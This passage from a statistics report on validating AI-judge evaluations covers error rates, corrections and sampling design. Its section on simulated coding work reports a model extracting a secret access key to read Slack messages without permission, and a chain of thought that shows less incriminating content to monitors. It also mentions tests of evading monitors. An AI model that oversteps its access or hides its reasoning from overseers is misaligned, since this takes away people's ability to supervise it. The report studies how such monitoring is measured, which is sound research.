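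Comparing the judge with physicians might not have revealed this problem, because the fault lies in what the criteria reward. If a long answer does meet more of the criteria, a judge that gives it more points is applying the criteria correctly. Validation against human labels tests whether the judge follows the grading scheme, so a judge can pass even if the scheme is flawed.

### Rare flags in simulated coding work

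The GPT-6 Astra report also uses an LLM judge to look for misaligned behavior, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in a simulation. The judge rated the severity of any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. It rated 34 of GPT-6 Astra's tasks (0.063%) 3 or higher, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 (0.135%).

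At such low rates, false alarms could account for most of the flags. A monitor that wrongly flagged one acceptable task in 1,600 would raise about 34 false alarms in this test. OpenAI reports that its monitor's highest rating, 4, has only ever come from false positives or from artificial cases designed to test the monitor, though no task in the comparison received that rating. OpenAI also describes four of the cases rated 3. In one, GPT-6 Astra extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. At least some of the flags therefore seem to be correct, but four examples are too few to show what share of the 34 are.

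If the monitor raised the same number of false alarms for both models, GPT-6 Astra's real reduction would be larger than 53%. Missed cases are a more serious problem for the comparison, because the monitor may miss them more often for one model than for the other. The monitor relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information than those of earlier models.

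If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe cases but only 40% of GPT-6 Astra's, and raised no false alarms, the 73 and 34 flags would correspond to about 91 and 85 real cases, and almost all of the improvement would disappear. The actual difference in sensitivity may be much smaller. OpenAI expects that highly destructive actions would often be obvious from the actions alone, and its clearest examples of evasion come from tests that instructed the model to evade the monitor. Other tests, which do not use this monitor on coding work, also found that GPT-6 Astra behaved better. But because a judge's sensitivity can differ between models, one that OpenAI had validated on an older model would need a new check on GPT-6 Astra.

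OpenAI measures the sensitivity of its monitors, which it calls "recall". It compares monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. The purpose is to measure how easy the model is to monitor, so OpenAI treats a fall in recall as a change in the model rather than a fault in the monitor. A fall in recall also affects any score that depends on the monitor. Recall has to be read with the false positive rate, because a monitor that flagged every task would have a recall of 100%.

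### When a weak judge gives a reassuring result

OpenAI tested whether its simulated coding tasks were realistic by showing GPT-5.6 Sol a real record of a task and a simulated one, and asking it to pick the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol picked GPT-6 Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time. It would have picked the simulated record about half the time if it could not tell the two apart, so the result suggests that the simulation is fairly realistic.

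However, a judge that was bad at spotting simulations would also score close to 50%. The test supports OpenAI's conclusion only to the extent that GPT-5.6 Sol can recognize an unrealistic record. Evaluators could check this by including some deliberately crude simulations and seeing whether the judge rejects them.

OpenAI faces a similar difficulty when it looks for reasoning about the test itself. It uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the tested model's chain of thought and judge whether the model behaved well because it thought it was being watched. OpenAI cautions that this judgment is an interpretation and cannot establish what caused the behavior. Human graders reading the same text would face the same limit, so high agreement with them would not establish the cause either.

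The report gives 95% confidence intervals for some of its other safety scores, including those from tests of whether the model resists attempts to bypass its safety training. Such intervals usually cover only the variation from testing a limited number of outputs, not the judge's errors.

### Developers' reasons for brevity

Developers leave details out of model reports for several reasons, which do not all apply equally to judge validation. Google DeepMind's model cards, including the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), are meant to provide "essential information", and the company publishes fuller results in separate safety reports. This keeps the cards short, but a reader who finds no validation figure in a card has to check the safety report before concluding anything.

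Sensitive material is a stronger reason for withholding details. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold test questions to avoid revealing dangerous information or to keep the questions out of future models' training data. Details of how the testers prompted the model could help attackers or have commercial value. Among research groups, Dev and colleagues did not publish the grading instructions for BioTAQ and TwistDNA because they contain sensitive biological content, and Said and Sani withheld the models' harmful responses.

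Both groups could still publish their validation results. Dev and colleagues printed the judges' errors on both biology datasets with confidence intervals, and readers can use these figures without seeing the questions. Said and Sani could have printed four counts without releasing the responses. Outside researchers cannot relabel responses that are withheld, which makes a clear account of the errors more important.

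Some validation results could be sensitive. A detailed list of the harmful requests that a judge misses might help attackers if the developer uses the same judge to monitor its users. A single pair of error rates for a whole evaluation would reveal much less. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers give any details they cannot publish to an independent third party, which can then confirm publicly that the testing followed good practice.

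Time is another constraint. Reed and colleagues note that developers sometimes test models under considerable pressure before a release, and collecting expert labels is slow. This could explain why a developer has no fresh validation for a new model, but it is a weaker reason for not publishing an existing one.

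## Why the confusion matrix is needed to read a failure rate

The judged failure rate combines the failures a judge caught with the acceptable outputs it flagged by mistake. How far it is from the true rate depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity and on how common failures are. Readers who know the sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true failure rate from the judged one, but they can't do this from percent agreement. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in the evaluation as in the validation set, and it becomes very imprecise when the judge is poor at distinguishing failures from acceptable outputs.

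### From the true rate to the judged rate

A judge flags a share of the true failures equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the acceptable outputs equal to its false positive rate. Weighting each share by how common that kind of output is gives the judged failure rate:

judged failure rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

This is exact within a validation set. In a larger evaluation, it gives the expected rate if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

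Judges A and B each agreed with the human graders on 95% of the same 500 outputs, but they produce very different failure rates:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| False positive rate (1 − specificity) | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| Judged rate if the true rate is 10% | 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.011 = 7.0% | 0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.051 = 14.2% |
| Judged rate if the true rate is 1% | 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.011 = 1.7% | 0.01 × 0.96 + 0.99 × 0.051 = 6.0% |

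At a true failure rate of 10%, Judge A's figure is too low and Judge B's is too high. At 1%, both are too high, and Judge B's is six times the true rate. Readers therefore can't work out the size or direction of the error from percent agreement alone.

The direction changes at the base rate where missed failures and false alarms cancel out:

crossover = false positive rate / (false positive rate + false negative rate)

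A judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below its crossover and understates it when the true rate is above. The crossover is 2.7% for Judge A and 56% for Judge B, so even Judge A, which misses 40% of failures, overstates the failure rate of a model that fails less than 2.7% of the time.

Judge errors also change comparisons between models. The difference between two judged failure rates is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 0 for a judge that flags failures and acceptable outputs at the same rate, and 1 for a perfect judge. It is 0.59 for Judge A and 0.91 for Judge B. If a developer cuts its model's true failure rate from 10% to 1%, the judged rate falls by a factor of about four with Judge A and a little over two with Judge B. Judge B shows the smaller relative improvement despite its higher J because its false alarms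 keep the judged rate above 5%.

The error in the judged rate still cannot exceed the disagreement rate, but that limit is loose. With 95% agreement, a judged rate of 7% is compatible with any true rate from 2% to 12%, and two models' judged rates would have to differ by more than 10 percentage points for their ranking to be certain. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, conclude that agreement would have to exceed 99% for every model to guarantee a correct ranking.

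### From the judged rate back to the true rate

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a solution in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which rearranges the identity to find the base rate:

corrected failure rate = (judged failure rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

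*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula in this form and adds the condition that the judge must flag true failures more often than acceptable outputs. Applied to the two judges, it recovers the true rate of 10% from both published figures:

- **Judge A:** (0.070 − 0.011) / (0.600 − 0.011) = 0.10
- **Judge B:** (0.142 − 0.051) / (0.960 − 0.051) = 0.10

A reader who knows only the judged rate and the 95% agreement cannot do this calculation, because it needs both error rates or figures that give them.

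The correction can raise one failure rate and lower another in the same study. If Said and Sani's judge had false positive and false negative rates of about 13% throughout the study, the correction would raise the overall failure rate from 64.8% to about 70% and lower the rate for Claude's answers to one Hausa phrasing from 23.3% to about 14%.

Some papers publish everything needed for the correction. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether points made by different reviewers were similar, so a "positive" is a similar pair rather than a failure. The paper reports a confusion matrix for 164 labeled pairs, in which the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It then corrects the rates for 65,704 pairs and states its assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

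### How Lee and colleagues calculate the uncertainty

Evaluators only estimate a judge's error rates, so a corrected failure rate is less certain than the raw one appears to be. Lee and colleagues combine the Rogan–Gladen correction with a confidence interval that covers both the limited number of evaluated outputs and the limited validation set. Converted so that failures are the positive class, their variance for the corrected rate is approximately:

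variance = [j(1 − j)/n + b² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − b)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here j is the judged failure rate among n outputs, b is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. The validation set contains m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable outputs. The first term in the brackets comes from the evaluation, and the other two come from the validation set. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also adjust the estimates slightly.

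Suppose Judges A and B each grade 10,000 new outputs with a true failure rate of 10%, and their error rates come from the 500 labeled outputs. Without the small-sample adjustments, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rate, ignoring judge error | 6.5% to 7.5% | 13.5% to 14.9% |
| Corrected rate | 7.1% to 12.9% | 7.8% to 12.2% |

The uncorrected intervals are narrow, but neither contains the true rate. Grading more outputs would make them narrower around the wrong number. It would narrow the corrected intervals only slightly, because most of their width comes from the validation set.

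Lee and colleagues therefore also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two classes. When the judge's error rates are small, the best ratio is approximately:

m₁ / m₀ = [j / (1 − j)] × √(false negative rate / false positive rate)

Their procedure estimates the error rates from a small pilot, for example ten outputs of each class, and then allocates the remaining labels. For Judge A, the rule assigns about 156 of 500 labels to failures instead of 50, which would reduce the margin of error from 2.9 to 2.3 percentage points. For Judge B, it assigns about 64, which would hardly change the margin.

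The researchers tested the method in a simulation with 1,000 outputs and 200 labels. The simulated judge caught 70% of wrong answers and accepted 90% of correct ones. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. At all but a few of those rates, intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Because the simulation gave the judge constant error rates, this result shows that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold.

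They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the votes for validation. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error close to zero for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate closely matched models.

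The correction did not always improve the ranking. The last two columns give the share of splits in which each method put all six models in the right order:

| Judge | Votes used for validation | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models well, so correcting them with few labels mostly added noise. This is a good reason to publish the raw rate alongside the corrected one.

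### Fourteen judges that rarely said no

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied judges with high agreement and very low sensitivity. They had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues treat valid feedback as the positive class. If failures are the positive class instead, these figures are a specificity above 96% and a sensitivity below 25%. A judge exactly at both limits would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% that a judge would reach by accepting everything.

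Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most sensitive judge, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. If 7.5% of the feedback were invalid, it would agree with the experts only about 82% of the time and report a failure rate of 19%, about two and a half times the true rate. Without the confusion matrix, a reader choosing a judge by percent agreement would reject the one that caught the most failures, and a reader relying on its raw failure rate would not know that the figure was too high.

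Adding judges helped less than one might expect because they made many of the same mistakes. All 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of it, while rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9%. Under the four-judge rule, the largest error in any model's failure rate was 2.8 percentage points.

The most accurate remedy applied the identity to every pair of model and judge. A regression used the 196 judged rates from 14 models and 14 judges to estimate 42 unknowns: a failure rate for each model and two error rates for each judge. Human labels for some of the models constrained the estimates. The largest error was 15.8 points with no labeled models. With five labeled models, the largest error on the held-out model was 1.2 points.

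Jain and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that each judge's error rates are stable across models. Their result suggests that the assumption held well enough for these six models on code feedback, but the study covers no other task, and newer judges may be less lenient.

### When the error rates change

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it evaluates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than chance.

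Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates made the error worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the interval to more than 100 points.

Similar error rates do not guarantee an accurate comparison either. On mathematics, the difference in Mistral Large's J between the two models was not statistically significant, and their true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

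In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) also found that one judge's J varied between model pairs. GPT-4o-mini's J was 0.43 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 0.14 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on fewer than 50 labels, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against human labels for more than 6,000 responses and found that the judges' accuracy often fell to near chance when the evaluated model, the attack or the type of harm changed. People labeled only responses that another judge had flagged, so the results apply to difficult cases and do not show how many failures judges miss among all responses.

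The judge error rates reported in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) are clearly inconsistent with its main results. The panel of LLM judges passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. But in the main evaluation, it flagged only 11.08% of responses to ordinary prompts and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to bypass a model's safeguards. If the false positive rate had been 37.9% there, the panel would have flagged about 38% of responses even if every one had been safe. Correcting the flagged rates for the reported errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives impossible failure rates of −59% and −42%.

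The safe responses in the validation set were probably harder to judge than those in the main evaluation. Maple and colleagues caution that their error rates are not precise point estimates. Readers can find the mismatch, which an agreement figure would have hidden, because the paper reports both rates.

This is a strong argument against borrowing error rates from another model or dataset, but a much weaker one for reporting percent agreement instead. Agreement also changes when the error rates change, and it changes with the base rate even when the error rates stay the same. Evaluators should say which models and prompts their error rates come from, and give separate rates for each model if they want to compare models.

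### When the judge is close to guessing

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the formula's inputs. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, J is 0.20, and a one-percentage-point error in the judged rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. In simulations with such a judge, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best alternatives.

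Too few labels in one class can make the correction useless, even if the validation set looks large overall. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the items that AI systems recommended existed in a catalog. For a film catalog, one of the judge's two error rates came from three labeled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

When correcting for the judge's errors gives a negative rate, researchers often replace it with zero. In the study of AI reviewers, this happens whenever the judged rate is below 3.2%, the judge's false positive rate. A corrected rate of 0% produced this way means that false positives could account for everything the judge flagged, so it is not good evidence that there were no actual positives.

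A reported failure rate cannot be corrected for the judge's errors when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, and in one test the judge reported no defects. The paper also works through an example in which a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2 reports defects in 10% of conversation turns. The true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates. The paper treats this range as a rough illustration because it measured sensitivity on types of defect rather than on single turns.

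A report should give the number of labeled outputs in each class as well as the error rates, because a sensitivity of 100% means little if it comes from three labeled failures. If Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is low or its interval includes zero, evaluators should say that the judge cannot support a precise failure rate instead of relying on the corrected rate.

### Correcting the rate without the two error rates

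Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's failure rate is from the human one in the validation set, then subtracts that difference from the judged rate in the full evaluation:

corrected rate = judged rate − (false positives − false negatives) / size of validation set

Judge B made 23 false positives and two false negatives among 500 outputs, so PPI subtracts 4.2 percentage points from its judged rate of 14.2%. Judge A made five false positives and 20 false negatives, so PPI adds 3.0 points to its judged rate of 7.0%, and both corrected rates are 10%.

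A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With a useless judge, it falls back on the human labels. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight is better still. These are the approximate 95% margins of error if each judge grades 10,000 outputs and people label a separate random sample of 500, with a true rate of 10%:

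| Method | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.6 points | ±2.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.9 points | ±2.2 points |
| PPI | ±2.0 points | ±2.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.9 points | ±1.7 points |

With Judge A, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the 500 human labels alone. The gap between methods can be much larger with weak judges and few labels. In tests on Chatbot Arena votes with about 40 to 50 labels, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 points for PPI++.

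PPI also works better when error rates differ between models, provided that the labels come from the model under evaluation. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead of Qwen, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. The 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, did not include the true lead.

The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the validation set to have a different base rate from the evaluation. Lee and colleagues simulated this by keeping the true accuracy at 50% in the evaluation and varying it from 25% to 75% in the validation set. PPI became biased and the Rogan–Gladen correction did not. The error in PPI is (1 − J) × (base rate in the validation set − base rate in the evaluation).

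This matters when evaluators include extra failures in a validation set, as they would for Judge A under the allocation rule. If half of the validation set were failures, unadjusted PPI would change Judge A's estimate from 7.0% to 26.4% and Judge B's from 14.2% to 13.6%, although the true rate is 10%. Evaluators can avoid this error by weighting the labels if they know how likely each output was to enter the validation set.

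PPI therefore weakens the claim that a correction always requires both error rates. The confusion matrix is still worth printing, because its four counts are enough for either method. The single difference that PPI uses is not enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it can be zero even for a judge that makes many errors of both kinds. The report should also explain how evaluators chose the labeled outputs, since this determines which correction is valid.

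### How many labels a judge can save

If people have labeled a random sample of the outputs, those labels already give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Adding the judge is worthwhile only if it makes the estimate more precise or lets evaluators collect fewer labels.

Lee and colleagues compared their correction with using human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test, AlpacaEval. Their formula implies that even a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 offers no advantage when the true failure rate is below about 6%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) examines how to test whether a failure rate is below a safety threshold. Its judge-based test beat direct testing with human labels only when the judge had high sensitivity and few false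 alarms.

These results concern the Rogan–Gladen correction and a closely related test, but better methods are also limited. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels if the judge's agreement with the reference labels is no higher than the evaluated model's score. They had in mind new models at least as capable as their judges, but the theorem depends only on the agreement rate and the score, so it also applies to a safety evaluation in which the judge errs at least as often as the model fails.

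Rare failures therefore make the limit hard to avoid. If a model behaves acceptably 99% of the time, the judge needs more than 99% agreement to escape it. The actual savings can be far smaller. The best possible method has the same precision as human labels alone with this many times the labels:

| True failure rate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Judge B can more than double the value of the labels when the base rate is 10%, because its error rate is then only half the model's failure rate. When the base rate is 1%, both judges add little, even though Judge B still catches 96% of failures.

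Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest gains on real data. On the MMLU knowledge test and on MT-Bench, using a judge helped less than doubling the number of labels would have, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges can reduce the number of labels needed by more when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. Having the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also helped, but still by less than doubling the labels would have when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

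The limit assumes that people can label a random sample of the evaluated model's outputs. Developers may have labels only for older models, as in the study by Jain and colleagues. The Rogan–Gladen correction or a similar method may then be the only way to estimate a new model's failure rate, and the result depends heavily on the judge's error rates being the same for the new model as for the older ones.

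When people have labeled a random sample of the evaluated model's outputs, the report should give the failure rate from those labels next to the judged and corrected rates, so readers can see whether the judge made the estimate more precise. Readers can also calculate this rate from the full confusion matrix by dividing the number of human-labeled failures by the size of the validation set.

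## How to collect, break down and print the validation data

Readers can use a confusion matrix only if they know how the evaluators chose the labeled outputs. If the evaluators chose them based on the judge's verdicts, a judge that misses a third of all failures can seem to miss almost none. A usable report also needs uncertainty intervals, separate counts for each evaluated model, and enough detail about the human graders for readers to decide how far to trust the reference labels.

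### Choosing outputs by the judge's verdict

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 outputs and flags 1,000 of them. People check 100 of the flagged outputs and find that 80 are harmful. They also check 100 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs and find that 5 are harmful. In the raw table of these 200 checked outputs, sensitivity is 80/85, or 94%, and specificity is 95/115, or 83%.

Both figures are wrong for the full set, because people checked one in 10 flagged outputs but only one in 90 unflagged ones. To estimate the full table, the evaluators have to multiply the flagged counts by 10 and the unflagged counts by 90.

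| | Harmful in sample | Harmless in sample | Weight | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 10 | 800 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 5 | 95 | 90 | 450 | 8,550 |

Sensitivity is now 800/1,250, or 64%, and specificity is 8,550/8,750, or 98%. The base rate falls from 42.5% in the raw table to 12.5%.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which occurs when the result of a test affects who receives the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a similar example, in which 100 of 500 people have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, compared with 40 of the 400 with a normal scan. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 58%. After weighting, they are 57% and 91%.

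Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed this weighting method, which uses the share of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients have it. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the method and extends it to three screening tests, which would correspond to choosing outputs by the verdicts of three judges. The weights are valid only if the evaluators pick outputs at random within each group. If they look mainly at suspicious unflagged outputs, they will find too many failures, and the weight of 90 will multiply the error.

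Some fractions are correct even without weights. Precision is 80% in both versions of the example because it depends only on flagged outputs. What readers can take from a raw table therefore depends on the sampling:

| How the evaluators chose the outputs | What the raw table estimates correctly |
|---|---|
| At random from all outputs | Every fraction |
| At random within each judge verdict | Precision, and the share of unflagged outputs that are failures |
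| At random within each true class | Sensitivity and specificity |

Evaluators use the last design when they add known failures to a validation set. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) states that this design assumes the labeled examples in each class are representative of that class in the evaluation. Failures that the evaluators wrote themselves may not be representative, since they could be easier to spot than real ones.

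Precision can also need weights if the sampling depends on more than the verdict. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tested two methods of making models describe behaviors that researchers had trained into them. A "positive" is a response that describes the trained behavior. The researchers sampled up to seven responses for each combination of behavior, method and verdict, and they write that this doesn't affect precision. That is true within each combination, but not for the overall precision of 64%. For one behavior, 25 of 28 rater votes supported the judge's positive verdicts, and for another, only 3 of 29 did. Equal quotas give these two behaviors about the same influence on the overall precision, even if the judge gave far more positive verdicts for one of them.

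### What to report about the sample

*Dear Algo* (2026), a study of a search and recommendation system, describes its sampling well. People checked 300 of the 48,876 records its judge had labeled.

| Judge's label | Records | Records checked | Records represented by each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 2,212 | 90 | 25 |
| Partial | 14,138 | 120 | 118 |
| Relevant | 32,526 | 90 | 361 |

Readers can calculate the weights in the last column from the other two columns. The paper also reports the dates of the records and which ones were excluded.

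Reports should give the number of outputs in each group, the number that people checked, and how the evaluators chose those outputs. They should also explain what happened to outputs without a clear label. In *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, LLM judges could not settle 175 of 1,445 cases, and the researchers counted these as negatives. Leaving them out would have raised the positive rate from 3.3% to 3.7%.

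Graders should not see the judge's verdict, because it could influence their own. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which used AI to label research publications, the human reviewer saw the source material but not the AI's labels or reasons. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* also hid which method produced each response.

Flagged and unflagged outputs should get human checks of the same quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An evaluator could make this mistake by having experts check the flagged outputs and less qualified graders check the rest.

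### A few missed failures can change the result

In the example with 10,000 outputs, the sensitivity of 64% depends heavily on the five harmful outputs that people found among the 100 unflagged ones they checked. If they had found four, sensitivity would be 69%, and with six, 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful runs from about 2% to 11%, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 44% to 80%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the flagged outputs.

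Sensitivity remains uncertain even when the sample contains no missed failures. The weighted sensitivity would be 100%, but up to 3.7% of the unflagged outputs could still be harmful, which would mean 333 missed failures and a sensitivity of 71%. Cronin and Vickers found a similar case in a published study of a cervical cancer test. Of the 435 participants, 122 received the definitive examination, and the reported sensitivity was 100%. A single false negative would have reduced that to 70%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

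Checking more unflagged outputs reduces the margin of error for sensitivity. If 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs are checked, that margin is about 20 percentage points. Checking 20 flagged and 180 unflagged outputs instead would reduce it to about 16 points, but would make the estimate of precision less certain.

Large weights have a similar effect in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors*. For one behavior, the judge marked 3% of one method's responses positive and 9% of the rival method's. Weighting the raters' votes gave estimates of 40% and 15%, which reversed the ranking. But for the first method, about seven responses represented the roughly 485 that the judge had marked negative. The reversal is a good reason to doubt the judge's ranking, but weak evidence that the new ranking is correct.

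### How many failures a validation set needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of failures in the validation set, not on its total size. Judge A caught 30 of 50 failures, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 46% to 72%. Judge B caught 48, so its interval is about 87% to 99%.

These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual "plus or minus" formula for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p among m outputs, the limits are:

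[p + z²/(2m) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If a judge catches all 50 failures, the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly suggests certainty. The Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

The usual formula is still good enough for planning. The standard error of sensitivity is √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. Solving for m gives:

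failures needed ≈ 3.84 × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

The last two columns below give the size of a random sample that would contain enough failures for a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Expected sensitivity | Failures for ±10 points | Failures for ±5 points | Sample for ±5 at a 10% base rate | Sample for ±5 at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 370 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
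| 80% | 60 | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 90% | 35 | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many failures. When failures are rare, few evaluators can check a random sample that large. They can instead check a larger share of the outputs that are likely to be failures, such as those a second judge flags, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They still need to check enough outputs that neither judge flags, because failures that both judges miss would otherwise go undetected.

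A validation set large enough to estimate percent agreement precisely can be too small to estimate sensitivity precisely. *Governance by Evidence* justified its sample of 1,000 publications with a formula for the margin of error of a proportion, which gives about 3 percentage points at most. That margin applies to figures calculated from all 1,000 items, such as percent agreement. If 5% of the items were failures, sensitivity would be calculated from only those 50 items, and its interval could be as wide as Judge A's.

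All these calculations assume that the outputs are independent. Answers to the same prompt often succeed or fail together, so 50 failures from five prompts contain less information than 50 from 50 prompts. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues had 1,445 reviews of only 31 research papers, so they calculated their intervals by resampling the papers instead of the reviews. *Dear Algo* resampled users for the same reason.

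### A separate matrix for each evaluated model

Suppose two models each fail 10% of the time. The judge's specificity is 0.98 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for Model 1 and 0.6 for Model 2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Failures caught | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Judged failure rate | 10.8% | 7.8% |

Model 2 appears to fail 28% less often, although both models fail at the same rate. If the evaluators pooled equal numbers of labels from both models, they would find a sensitivity of 0.75. Correcting the judged rates with that figure would give 12.1% and 7.9%, which makes the false difference larger. Only separate matrices for the two models would reveal the problem.

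Both error rates, misses and false alarms, matter in this comparison. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge, Mistral Large, ranked Gemma and Qwen in the wrong order. It caught similar shares of their wrong answers, 35% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen. But it flagged 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's, so most of the bias came from false alarms.

On engineering questions, the main difference was in sensitivity. The same judge caught 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in Youden's J was not, because the judge also marked a slightly larger share of Qwen's correct answers as wrong. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 9.3 percentage points ahead, when its true lead was 1.2 points. Reporting only J for each model would have hidden the difference in sensitivity, which is the likely cause of this error.

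Separate matrices need many more labels. With 50 failures from each model, the margin of error for the 30-point difference between sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.6 is about 16 percentage points, so the evaluators could detect the difference. With 10 failures from each, the margin is about 36 points, and they probably could not.

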